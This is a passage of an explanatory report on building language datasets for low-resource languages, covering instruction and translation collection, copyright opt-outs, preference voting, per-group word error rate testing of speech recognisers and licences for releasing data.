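In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and machine-translated Basque instructions. Adding 4.3 million Basque documents made the biggest difference, raising accuracy on Basque tests by up to 12 percentage points when the training included no other Basque. Starting from a version of Llama that already followed instructions worked best. A larger model built this way, without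 any Basque instructions, came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of the time.

An organiser with little money should therefore collect general text first. But the model then learns what counts as a good answer mostly from English. The experiment might not have revealed this drawback, because the human judges rated content and language quality, not whether an answer suited Basque customs.

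### Translating and writing new sentences

In Likho India, BhashaDaan's writing task, visitors translate a sentence shown on the screen. Translation software learns from pairs of original and translated sentences, and some languages have far more of these pairs than others. In May 2022, AI4Bharat counted 11.2 million translated sentences for Hindi in existing collections and none for nine of India's 22 scheduled languages, including Santali, Dogri and Maithili.

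Bhashini's guidelines for collecting data, which the Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages has published online, classify data by how people and machines produced it. Three of the categories involve human work:

- **Manual:** language experts follow detailed guidelines and work from scratch.
- **Post-edited:** people correct the output of a model.
- **Crowdsourced:** volunteers or paid workers contribute through a platform such as BhashaDaan, largely unsupervised.

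The guidelines describe crowdsourced data as useful for training, although no one can guarantee its quality. Test data must be produced manually. Independent certifiers, who should be translators with at least 15 years' experience, check all of the test translations but only a tenth of the training translations.

These categories show how careful the work was, but not whose language it represents. An expert may write textbook Hindi where a volunteer would write what her neighbours say. The guidelines partly allow for this by accepting English words in sentences from everyday conversation, which should make up at least a quarter of the total, but they ask translators to avoid such words in formal text.

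*Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university team in Kenya gathered 30,000 sentences each in Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, with translations into Kiswahili. These were the researchers' home languages, and little writing had been published in them. Some contributors made up sentences or copied them from public domain material. Others signed a consent form and recorded conversations, which the team transcribed. Several wanted to use the Bible, but most Kenyan translations are under copyright, so the team suggested they write something inspired by a Bible story instead.

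The contributors received small stipends and were all known to members of the team. Twelve "data collection leads", seven women and five men, earned a monthly salary for recommending contributors, writing sentences and correcting other people's spelling, grammar and translations. Mbogho and colleagues recruited through acquaintances because they feared that an open call would attract people who did not know the languages well. They acknowledge that this approach may not work for larger projects. It also meant that the sentences came from a few people's acquaintances.

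During transcription, the team replaced words from other languages with Kidaw'ida ones. About half a million people speak Kidaw'ida, and Mbogho and colleagues are alarmed at how quickly Kiswahili words are displacing its vocabulary. As with the isiXhosa numerals, the replacement preserves words that may disappear, but it leaves the text with fewer borrowed words than everyday speech. Keeping both versions, as IndicVoices does with its transcripts, would have preserved the Kidaw'ida words and also recorded how people speak.

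The collections are also small. At ten words per sentence, 30,000 sentences come to about 300,000 words, while Iceland has given OpenAI more than four billion. The Kenyan data can help adapt an existing translation model, but it is not enough on its own to train a chatbot in a language.

### How a machine's habits enter human data

Correcting a machine translation is quicker than translating from scratch, but editors tend to fix only the errors and leave wording they would not have chosen themselves.

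Suppose a program translates "Where do you live?" into Hindi as *Aap kahan rehte hain?* The sentence is correct, but *aap* is the polite word for "you" and *rehte* is a masculine form. A translator who imagined talking to a girl of her own age might have written *Tum kahan rehti ho?* If she is editing the program's translation instead, she finds no mistake and leaves it unchanged. The dataset then contains a polite, masculine sentence that she might not have written herself.

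The effect adds up over thousands of sentences. Suppose translators working from scratch would use *aap* in 60 out of 100 sentences like this one, while the program uses it in 95. If editors change seven of the 35 sentences they would have written differently, *aap* still appears in 88. A new model trained on the edited sentences will learn to use the polite form more often than translators would, and editors may later start from that model's output.

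India's guidelines are meant to limit the influence of machine output on translations. Translators preparing training data should see the output of several programs instead of one, and the software should record when they rely on it. Seeing several versions helps only if they differ, which is less likely if the programs were trained on the same public data. Translators may not use any machine output for test data, because a program could then score well just by resembling the one that produced the draft.

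The guidelines also tell translators to keep the politeness of the original. This is often impossible when translating from English, because "you" does not show how polite the speaker is. The translator has to choose a level of politeness or, in post-editing, decide whether to keep the one in the machine translation.

### Using text that already exists

Most of the text that a language model needs was written before anyone thought of a campaign. Bhashini's data-sharing policy treats existing material in four ways:

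- It uses text that is out of copyright or under an open licence.
- It uses text on government websites, unless the ministry or other body responsible opts out.
- It uses other material that is publicly available online, unless the copyright owner opts out through Bhashini's website.
- It uses privately held material only with the owner's explicit permission.

When an owner opts out, Bhashini removes the material from its published datasets within 15 days. It treats recordings the same way. If a recording is already public, Bhashini assumes that using it has no additional impact on the people in it, unless someone opts out. For private recordings, it requires explicit consent at the time of collection.

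The policy's justification is that companies have huge amounts of public and private data, while public projects have too little. Asking the owner of every web page in 22 languages would also take years, and many owners would never reply. But an opt-out protects only people who know they need it. A blogger would have to discover that her posts were in a dataset, find the right page and write to Bhashini before the 15 days began. By then other developers may have copied the dataset or trained models on it, and the policy covers only what Bhashini publishes.

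The treatment of recordings is harder to defend. A farmer who agreed to a radio interview did not agree to have the recording used to train speech software. The broadcaster probably owns the copyright and may not object, so the opt-out policy may not be designed for the person who has a reason to opt out. Public recordings can also be used to imitate a person's voice, which is certainly an additional impact.

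Credit also goes mainly to the organiser. Dataset builders release their work under CC BY, which requires users to name the source, and Bhashini links to the original text where possible. BhashaDaan's volunteers have no right to credit, since they release their contributions under CC0.

Iceland asked writers before using their work. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs explains in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) that authors worried about lost sales and software that could imitate their style. The national language technology programme negotiated a compromise with the Writers' Union. Authors contribute manuscripts, and the programme splits them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and by default removes the authors' names. This makes it hard to reconstruct a book or to ask a model for text in a particular author's style. It also prevents the model from learning how a story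 develops over several chapters.

Iceland benefited because a single union could negotiate for its authors. India has no comparable body for everyone who has written online in 22 languages, but Bhashini could ask the larger publishers and broadcasters for permission first and use the opt-out only for owners it cannot trace.

Indian copyright policy on AI training is still unsettled. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2026), a government committee rejected a general exception for training commercial AI because it would leave creators powerless to seek compensation. Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, argues instead for an exception with an opt-out for publicly accessible data, much like Bhashini's policy, and for commercial licences for private collections.

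### Iceland's 40 volunteers

In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to persuade them to support Icelandic. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. According to an announcement published in Arctic Today when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 volunteers had been training the model for "the past few weeks".

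OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes a process in which a volunteer entered a prompt, the model produced four answers, and the volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. Each round produced both a preference judgement and an instruction with a good answer. Because the ideal answers were post-edited model output, they could retain any habits of GPT-4 that the volunteers did not think worth correcting.

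Miðeind had earlier tried to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI writes that the new method gives results with just 100 examples, but reports no measurements. The company shows that GPT-3 and ChatGPT got Donald Duck's Icelandic name wrong, while GPT-4 correctly gave *Andrés Önd*. This is weak evidence for the volunteers' influence, because GPT-4 was a much more capable model in any case.

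After one round of training, the model still made mistakes in Icelandic. When asked whether babies in Iceland commonly nap outdoors in prams, it correctly answered that they do, but with errors in grammar and spelling.

The collaboration then turned to general text, and by September 2024 Iceland had made over four billion words available to OpenAI, which first used them in GPT-4 Turbo and then in all later models. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs reports that Miðeind's tests confirmed gradual improvement with each update. OpenAI was also improving its models in other ways, such as handling the Icelandic alphabet more efficiently, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from the volunteers or the text.

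OpenAI's account does not give the volunteers' ages, occupations or home regions. The omission matters little for correcting grammar, on which educated Icelanders mostly agree, but more for questions such as what counts as an insult. The ministry notes that norms differ within communities, and it was preparing a public campaign in which Icelanders could help decide which kinds of speech a model should avoid.

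### Aya's volunteers around the world

The Aya project, led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asked volunteers to write instructions in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that the final dataset has 204,114 instructions with answers in 65 languages. The team had planned for 101 languages, but dropped some that received too few contributions and added others, such as Wolof, because volunteers contributed so much.

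About 68% of Aya's contributors were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35, so they were not a representative sample of speakers. Asian languages accounted for 59% of contributions and African languages for 27%. Aya was still far less concentrated in English than OpenAssistant, a similar volunteer project that began in 2022 and also collected judgements of answers. English made up half of OpenAssistant's data, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

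Aya used a public leaderboard to motivate volunteers. Writing a new instruction and answer earned two points, while improving an existing pair earned up to three. This may have steered volunteers towards editing, although original writing was the best way to get examples from their own cultures.

Singh and colleagues combined the volunteers' examples with existing datasets, which they translated or fitted into templates, to make a collection of 513 million examples. Less than 0.1% of these came directly from the volunteers' writing and editing. The training mixture described in *Aya Model* (2024) included 18.9 million examples from the templates alone. The volunteers also wrote many of the templates in their own languages, so their influence was greater than the count of their examples suggests. But the model still learned much of how it answers from datasets that other people had designed,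 often in English.

### France asks the public to vote

France runs a permanent public service for collecting preference judgements. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website operated by the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital department. Visitors tick a box to consent to the reuse of their data, then ask anything they like. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and visitors can vote for the better answer before the site reveals which models they were. Between October 2024 and February 2026 the site collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French.

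Users of the site don't create an account or give their age, region or education. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it means the votes can't be weighted by these characteristics. Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be already interested in AI, and that schools and universities use the site heavily. A national digital skills programme expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026, so young people may soon cast most of the votes.

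Before publication, software removes every conversation that seems to contain personal data, about 5% of the total. People know that their prompts may become public, so few ask about confidential work. Voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and a model trained on their votes could learn to pad its answers.

There is little evidence so far that the votes have changed any model. The licence bars developers from training on answers from commercial models and some open ones, and allows them to use those answers only for analysis and testing. Of the 778 people who had asked for access to the data on one platform, 25 answered a survey, and about eight of them said they used the data to train models. For now, the clearest result is a public ranking of models by French voters.

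The Basque project also ran a 14-day public vote, in which 1,680 people made 12,890 judgements. Unlike the French site, it asked participants about their education and command of the language, and most had a degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level. The organisers offered prizes for activity and had to ban some people who voted carelessly to win them. Sainz and colleagues used the votes to rank their models and published the votes for others to use in training.

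### How 40 judges can set a country's form of address

Many languages have both a formal and a familiar word for "you". Suppose a developer shows 40 judges, all from the same city, two answers that differ only in this word. Thirty choose the formal answer and ten the familiar one.

Developers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that:

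P(formal preferred) = e^r(formal) / (e^r(formal) + e^r(familiar))

Here P is 30/40, or 0.75. The formal answer is three times as likely to win as the familiar one, so its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Training then pushes the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formulation, the ideal result is:

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

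The odds compare how often the chatbot uses the formal and the familiar word, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used both words equally at first, the new odds are 3^(1/β) to 1:

| β | Odds of formal to familiar | Share of formal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

The chatbot reproduces the judges' split only if β is 1, but developers commonly use much lower values. At 0.1, a quarter of the judges have practically no influence on the result. Even when β is 1, a chatbot set to give its most likely answer will always be formal.

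The result may also be wrong for the country as a whole. Suppose the city has 10% of the population, and 75% of people there prefer the formal word, compared with 40% elsewhere. The national share is then 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 40% = 43.5%, so most people prefer the familiar word, but the chatbot addresses almost everyone formally.

Hiring 400 judges from the same city would only measure the city's preference more precisely. Spreading the 40 judges across the country would remove the bias but leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to show which word most people prefer. Detecting a majority this narrow would take about 220 randomly chosen judges.

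Real panels are often smaller than this. *JuICE* (2026) had ten Koreans identify cultural errors in models' answers. Nine were women, and eight were 24 or younger. Thirteen of its 14 Bangladeshi judges were men. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, attributes part of the problem to a shortage of people who know the language and culture well enough to judge a chatbot's answers.

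A small panel can still be chosen with care. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) had only six contributors, but the organisers recruited four Muslims and two Hindus because forms of address and words for relatives differ between the two groups in Bangladesh. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) relied on 40 people, two or three per country, 95% of whom lived in their native country. A second expert checked a tenth of the data and agreed with the first in about 90% of cases. This suggests the judgements were consistent, but two or three people cannot represent the regions and generations of a whole country.

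The question judges are asked also matters. The Arabic project asked whether an answer reflected behaviour that people in the country prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead asked 3,603 people in five countries for their own opinions. Someone who likes the familiar word may know that most people expect the formal one, so the same judges could give different judgements depending on the question.

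A chatbot may not need a single default form of address, because it can use the formal one with strangers and switch when the user writes familiarly. To teach it this, the developer has to show the judges both types of conversation and record which type each choice was about.

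## Testing how models treat different groups of speakers

A speech recogniser can have a low overall word error rate (WER) and still fail most people from one region or age group. To find such failures, an organiser needs a test set with enough speakers from each group, a separate WER for each group, and an estimate of how much of the difference between groups could be due to chance.

### How an average conceals a gap

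Suppose 90% of the words in a test set come from speakers of the standard variety, and a recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 10% on their speech. The other 10% come from dialect speakers, for whom the WER is 40%. The overall WER is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%, which is a fair forecast for speech in this mixture. Weighting the two groups equally gives 25%. Dialect speakers need the separate figures to learn that they can expect four times as many errors as standard speakers.

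Overall WER can improve while the gap between standard and dialect speakers grows. If a new version of the recogniser has a WER of 8% for standard speakers and 50% for dialect speakers, the overall WER falls to 12.2%. A developer who compares only overall figures would release the new version.

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. The strongest system, Sarvam Audio, had a word error rate (WER) of 5.0% for Hindi and 20.9% for Bhojpuri, which the Indian census counts as Hindi. Pooling the two in proportion to their census speakers (322 million and 51 million) would give a "Hindi" WER of 7.2%.

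### Choosing the test speakers

A test set needs minimum numbers of speakers by region, age, gender, education and first language. Equal numbers per group make each group's word error rate about equally precise, and the organiser can weight the groups by population to get a national rate. A test set that mirrors the population would have too few speakers from small groups to measure their error rates precisely.

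Organisers usually take the test set from the campaign's own recordings, as Javed and colleagues did for IndicVoices. Even when no speaker appears in more than one set, the test speakers are recruited in the same way as the training speakers and recorded with the same prompts and similar equipment. If the campaign missed a group, as Swivuriso missed Sesotho speakers over 60, the test set will miss that group too.

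Marivate and colleagues show that testing a recogniser on its own campaign's data can be misleading. They trained one on NCHLT, an older South African collection of read speech, and it had a WER of 14% on other NCHLT recordings. Its WER was 71% on Swivuriso, which includes unscripted speech that people recorded mostly at home. A recogniser trained on Swivuriso did much better across the two collections, with a WER of 24% on Swivuriso's test set and 29% on NCHLT.

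An independent test set should therefore reach people by a different route, such as clinics or telephone services. Voice of India only partly meets this standard. It samples 139 regional clusters in proportion to their population, but it recruited its 36,691 speakers through Josh Talks, a large online platform. The team also discarded segments that software rated as poor audio or identified as another language. These filters probably removed some of the speech that recognisers transcribe least accurately, including dialect, so the true error rates may be higher.

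Recording conditions alone can make a large difference to error rates. *Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark for 22 Indian languages, reports that the best systems had a word error rate of roughly 10–15% on its easier recordings and 27–34% on recordings from uncontrolled everyday settings. Amazon's system went from 12.2% to 36.8%.

Organisers also have to choose whether to publish the test set or keep it private. Kaur and colleagues point out that Indian government departments have no objective way to check a supplier's claims, and they recommend public test sets covering dialects, mixed-language speech and different demographic groups. However, developers can tune their models to a public test. Bhogale and colleagues found that systems that did well on the public FLEURS benchmark often did much worse on their own benchmark, most of which they keep private. Kaur and colleagues suggest regularly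 updating the public sets to address tuning. An organiser could also publish a sample and the full design, and let an independent body run the private part of the test for anyone who applies.

### How many speakers a comparison needs

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend calculating a WER for each speaker and then averaging the speakers in each group. Otherwise, one person who recorded 500 clips can dominate the result. The number of speakers each group needs is roughly:

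n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the organiser wants to be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in the same group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Herron and colleagues consider 15 percentage points a reasonable value for σ, which gives:

| Gap to detect | Speakers needed per group |
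|---|---|
| 20 points | 9 |
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 141 |

Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because people in the same group still differ. Combining characteristics quickly raises the number of speakers needed. Five regions, four age bands and two genders make 40 combinations, which would take 1,400 speakers at 35 each. Most organisers will have to choose a few comparisons in advance and merge the remaining groups.

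The organiser can use the same standard deviation to calculate the uncertainty to report. If 35 speakers have an average WER of 20%, the standard error is 15 / √35 = 2.5 points, so the organiser should publish a range of about 15% to 25%.

Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, because one unusual voice can distort the average of a small group. This makes sense for studying how accent affects recognition, but it is risky for judging a public service, since the excluded speakers may include people with speech disorders, for whom the service works worst. An organiser can report the average with and without the outliers, along with the share of speakers whose WER exceeds some limit, such as 50%.

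### Lahaja: Hindi in many accents

Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on IndicVoices, built *LAHAJA*, a test set of Hindi spoken with different accents. It contains 12.5 hours of recordings from 132 people in 83 districts. For 122 of them Hindi was a second, third or fourth language, and their first languages covered 19 of the 22 scheduled languages. The sample had 65 men and 67 women, with roughly equal numbers in four age bands. Each person read 20 sentences and commands, answered eight questions, and named five numbers, dates, people, cities and so on.

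The team tested four existing systems and trained its own:

| System | Training data | WER |
|---|---|---|
| MMS (Meta) | Over 1,000 languages | 34.4% |
| Whisper V3 (OpenAI) | 680,000 hours in over 100 languages | 32.4% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | Not published | 28.6% |
| Chirp (Google) | Not published | 22.3% |
| IndicASR, Hindi only | 65 hours of Hindi | 19.4% |
| IndicASR, multilingual | 1,509 hours in 22 languages, including the same 65 of Hindi | 16.7% |
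| IndicASR, more Hindi | 2,285 hours of Hindi from three collections | 14.3% |

These systems date from 2024 and the best current ones are more accurate, but the differences between speakers are more relevant here. The WER of the best model tested ranged from 10.5% for native Urdu and Sindhi speakers to 20.5% for native Assamese speakers. It generally rose from central and western India towards the north-east and south, where most first languages are less like Hindi. Kannada and Malayalam speakers were exceptions, with lower error rates than the researchers expected.

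The multilingual model's results support their explanation that first languages matter. The model was trained on no more Hindi than the smallest model, but it was also trained on Assamese, Tamil and the other languages whose sounds influence these accents, and its WER was 2.7 points lower. Some of this gain may come from having 23 times as much training data in total.

The groups are too small to rank accents with any confidence. Urdu has three speakers with 15 minutes of speech in total, and Assamese has six speakers. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 11 points, slightly more than the observed gap of 10. The broad pattern across regions is more convincing because it rests on many more people, but Javed and colleagues give no margins of error. People also chose their own topics. The best model's WER on farming was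 20.5%, so a language group that talked more about farming would look harder to understand.

The content of the speech mattered at least as much as the accent. The best model's word error rate (WER) was 12.9% on sentences from Wikipedia and 24.4% when people listed names, dates and numbers. Google's system had a WER of 63.2% on the lists and 52.3% on requests to government services. This may partly reflect formatting, since a system that writes digits where the transcript spells out the number is marked wrong on those words. The new models also had an advantage because the team had trained them on IndicVoices, and Lahaja reuses its kinds of prompts.

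### Results from other collections

In April 2026 Bhogale and colleagues reported larger geographical differences in Voice of India, although they tested people in their own languages rather than Hindi. Average WER by district ranged from about 4% in Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. Most of the Hindi-speaking north was below 10%, while Kerala, inland Karnataka and northern Bihar had much higher error rates. Differences by gender, age and income were small, and error rates were about 3–4% lower for women than for men.

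The two extreme districts are weaker evidence than the regional pattern. Among several hundred districts, a few will have very high or low figures by chance, especially those with few speakers. The 390 Bhojpuri speakers, for example, come from 99 districts, or about four per district.

The test also showed error rates of 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far to the south of their home state. A collection organised by place can easily miss this problem. Vaani records only native residents of each district, so its own test data would leave out migrants like these.

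The Finnish benchmarks are less detailed. Moisio and colleagues trained models to detect a speaker's age, gender and dialect and the topic of the recording, but their speech recognisers' word error rates of 21.8% and 24.0% are averages over the whole test set. The test set's 103 speakers would be enough to compare about three broad groups, but not Finland's many local dialects. If women make up 70% of the test speakers, as they do of the donors, the smallest gender gap the test could reliably detect is about nine percentage points.

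For Swivuriso, Marivate and colleagues report results by language and type of speech, but not by age or gender. Training Whisper on the new data cut its word error rate from 223% to 13% for Setswana and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert extra words. The data include age and gender labels, but the test sets have at most 25 speakers per language. With 12 or 13 speakers of each gender, only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more would be reliably detectable.

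The Catalan collection is large enough to test by accent. Balearic speech makes up about 2% of its 3,500 hours, or 70 hours, and a test with 35 speakers at five minutes each would need only three hours. But the platform collects accent, age and gender through registration, which Armentano-Oller and colleagues note is optional, and recordings without an accent label could not be used in the test. Herron and colleagues count Common Voice among the collections whose labels are too unreliable for this purpose.

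### Whether the collection causes the gaps

Differences in error rates do not show what caused them. A campaign may have recorded too few people from a group, used prompts that suited other groups better, or transcribed the group's speech inconsistently. Some models also handle unfamiliar speech worse than others. Groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the characteristic used to label them.

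Herron and colleagues demonstrated this last problem with Fair-speech, an English test set in which 593 paid participants give commands to a smart speaker. In the raw results, the word error rate was about twice as high for men as for women, and it was highest for people aged 31 to 45. But the men in the sample were far more likely than the women to be Black, and all three recognisers made more errors on Black speakers. When the researchers compared only people who matched on every other recorded characteristic, the gaps by age and gender disappeared, while the gap for Black speakers remained.

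An organiser who had seen only the first result might have recruited more men. This may also be why some published studies find worse recognition for women and others for men.

**Too few speakers.** The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the training data and keep everything else the same. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, did this for Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. They trained one type of model on 12 different sets of recordings and tested every version on the same speech, balanced by dialect and gender. Five of the results are:

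| Training data | Hours | WER, Ulster | WER, Connacht | WER, Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three dialects equally | 37 | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| No Ulster | 38 | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| No Connacht | 37 | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| No Munster | 37 | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |
| All three equally, much more data | 144 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

The first four sets are about the same size, so the total amount of speech does not explain the differences. Leaving out Ulster speakers raised their WER by 13 points, and leaving out Munster speakers raised theirs by 12. Leaving out Connacht speakers raised theirs by only five, probably because Connacht lies between Ulster and Munster and its dialect sounds similar to Munster's.

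Error rates were highest for Ulster speakers with every training set that had equal hours from each dialect, including the largest. This is probably because Connacht and Munster recordings improve recognition of each other's speakers, so two thirds of a balanced set is useful to the south and only one third closely matches the north. Adding 30 hours of Ulster speech to a balanced set of 53 hours cut the word error rate for Ulster from 37.4% to 31.0%, but it also helped Munster, so the gap between them narrowed only from 6.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect more speech from Ulster than from elsewhere. They left out the language model that would normally correct some errors, so the error rates are high, but the comparison between dialects is fair.

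A similar experiment on gender gave no clear answer. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (*Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, 2025) trained a small version of Whisper on 11 sets of English audiobooks, with women's share of the recordings rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The model trained without women's recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men. When women made 80% of the recordings, the WER was 9.6% for women and 10.2% for men.

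ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that 60–70% women is the best compromise, but the evidence is thin. Overall WER was 9.1% at 60%, 7.6% at 70% and 9.9% at 80%. These differences look more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of gender, and the test had only 33 speakers. Whisper had also already been trained on a huge amount of speech, so the results do not show what happens when a model is trained without women's speech. The Irish results are much better evidence that leaving out a group harms it.

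**Unsuitable prompts.** No experiment on prompts is as well controlled as the Irish one. The NCHLT recogniser performed poorly on Swivuriso, which fits the idea that read speech prepares a model badly for everyday speech, but the two collections also differ in their speakers, microphones and subjects. An organiser could test the effect directly by asking the same people to read sentences and answer questions, training one model on each kind of recording, and testing both on new speakers from each group.

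Some of the errors in Swivuriso were in the transcripts. Part of the text that people read aloud came from the web, and one passage was written in English although the speaker had said it in isiZulu. The recogniser wrote the isiZulu words, and each one was counted as an error. Such faults help to explain why the word error rate was higher for read speech than for unscripted speech in isiZulu (20.9% against 17.8%) and Sesotho (22.6% against 15.3%). In Tshivenda, the rate was lower for read speech (6.7% against 15.2%).

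Inconsistent spelling can create a gap in word error rate (WER) between groups even if the recogniser handles them equally well. If transcribers disagree more about one dialect than another, speakers of that dialect will seem harder to recognise. To check for this, an organiser can have two people transcribe the same sample from each group and publish their rate of disagreement next to the WER.

Systems that perform similarly in a majority language can perform very differently for minorities. In Voice of India, Amazon's system had a word error rate of 6.8% for Hindi and 32.9% for Chhattisgarhi, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 6.0% and 17.2%. The speakers, prompts and transcripts were the same, so the difference comes from the systems, including whatever data their developers used. A government buying a service could reduce the gap by choosing a different supplier, without collecting more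 speech.

Wider research also suggests that a campaign can address only some of the causes of bias. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai et al., 2026), a review of more than 400 studies, describes three ways bias enters speech systems. Some comes from society, for instance when collections favour prestigious ways of speaking. Some comes from technical choices, such as telephone compression that degrades women's speech more than men's. The rest appears when people use a system in conditions its designers did not expect, such as talking freely to a recogniser trained on read speech. Better recruitment and prompts help with the first and third, but recording over the phone may introduce the second.

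Lin and colleagues cite studies in which automated job interview systems transcribed second-language speakers less accurately, and medical dictation systems made more errors with accented speech, including errors that can change a drug's name or dose.

### When WER marks good transcripts wrong

WER allows only one correct way to write each sentence. This works poorly for Indian languages, in which people often use English words and spell them in several ways in the local script. Writing "log in" for "login", for example, counts as two errors.

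A remedy called orthographically informed WER accepts any of several spellings at each point in the sentence and scores the recogniser against the closest match. Voice of India and *Vimarsha* both use it. Bhogale and colleagues had a Gemini model list valid variants, based on the human transcript and the tested systems' output, and then remove the wrong ones. When at least four of the eight best systems agreed on a wording that was missing from the list and clearly differed in meaning, people listened to the recording. Half-finished words were optional, so a system could leave them out without penalty.

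*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) compares the method with human judgement. People corrected a recogniser's output, and the researchers counted the changes to get a "perceived" WER. Standardising spellings automatically before scoring lowered the ordinary WER by an average of 1.5 points. Accepting several spellings lowered it by a further 4.9 points, but it was still 6.9 points from the perceived WER. This gap was only 1.5 points for Malayalam and was particularly large for Telugu and Konkani.

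The perceived figure is also imperfect, because people who correct a machine's text tend to leave some of its wording in place. Even so, the results mean that ordinary WER can overstate errors by more than most of the gaps between groups. Comparisons between languages are especially unreliable if one has more flexible spelling than the other.

Accepting variants carries risks for dialect speakers. A language model is likely to produce more spellings of standard words than of dialect words, so the list of accepted variants may cover standard speech better than dialect. A long list can also give a perfect score to a recogniser that replaces dialect forms with standard ones. An organiser can address both problems by having dialect speakers check the list and by reporting a strict score against the verbatim transcript alongside the lenient one.

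No version of WER detects failures that happen before transcription. Lin and colleagues describe systems that treat a long pause as the end of a turn and cut off people who need time to find their words. Most test sets contain pre-cut clips, so these speakers can have a good WER and still be unable to use the service. To find this problem, an organiser has to let people from each group use the finished service and count how many complete a task, such as booking a clinic appointment.

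## Releasing the data, later uses and withdrawal

An organiser that has collected and tested its data has to decide who may have it and on what terms. The decision is hard to reverse, and it limits what the organiser can do if someone misuses a recording or a contributor asks for it back.

### Four forms of release

CC0, which BhashaDaan and Common Voice both use, is the most open form of release. Anyone may copy, alter, sell or republish the data without naming the source, so the organiser has no licence conditions to enforce. People who apply CC0 also waive, as far as the law allows, publicity and privacy rights in a person's "image or likeness". Bhashini requires BhashaDaan's contributors to apply CC0 to their own recordings, so they make this waiver themselves. Whether "likeness" includes a voice probably depends on the country.

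CC BY, the IndicVoices licence, also permits any use, but users must credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Users who leave out the credit lose the licence, but regain it if they correct the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. The organiser cannot cancel the licence of users who comply. In countries where copyright law lets developers train models without permission, they do not need the licence to do so and do not have to credit the source.

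CC BY does not cover a speaker's privacy or personality rights, so she may have a claim under her own country's law if someone imitates her voice. But she would have to find the imitator and bring the claim herself.

Some organisers ask people to register before downloading CC BY data. Under the Indian Institute of Science's *Terms and Condition* (2023) for its RESPIN speech collection, downloaders press "I agree" and give their name, organisation, email address and phone number. They also accept that an arbitrator in Bengaluru will settle disputes. But CC BY lets them pass the data on, and they may not add conditions when they do, so the institute's list covers only people who got the data directly from the institute.

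The Language Bank of Finland can pass the donated speech to researchers, universities and companies that need it to study language or AI, develop AI services or teach these subjects. Academics get it free, and everyone must follow the data protection terms. The Language Bank also links to privacy notices that its users have published, so donors can look up some of the organisations that use its collections. The permitted purposes are broad enough to include speech synthesis, but the Language Bank knows who received the speech from it and can hold them to the terms.

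On Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, the depositor chooses the terms, and downloaders need an account.

| Form of release | Example | Who can get the data | What the organiser can enforce | Does it know who has a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | BhashaDaan | Anyone | No licence conditions | No |
| CC BY | IndicVoices | Anyone | Credit, a link to the licence and a note of changes | First downloaders only, if they register |
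| Access by application | Donate Speech, Finland | Researchers and companies with a suitable purpose | Permitted purposes and data protection terms | Yes |
| Depositor's own terms | Datasets on Mozilla Data Collective | Account holders, subject to the depositor's approval if required | The depositor's licence, against the people who accepted it | Yes, for downloads from the platform |

### Reasons for open release

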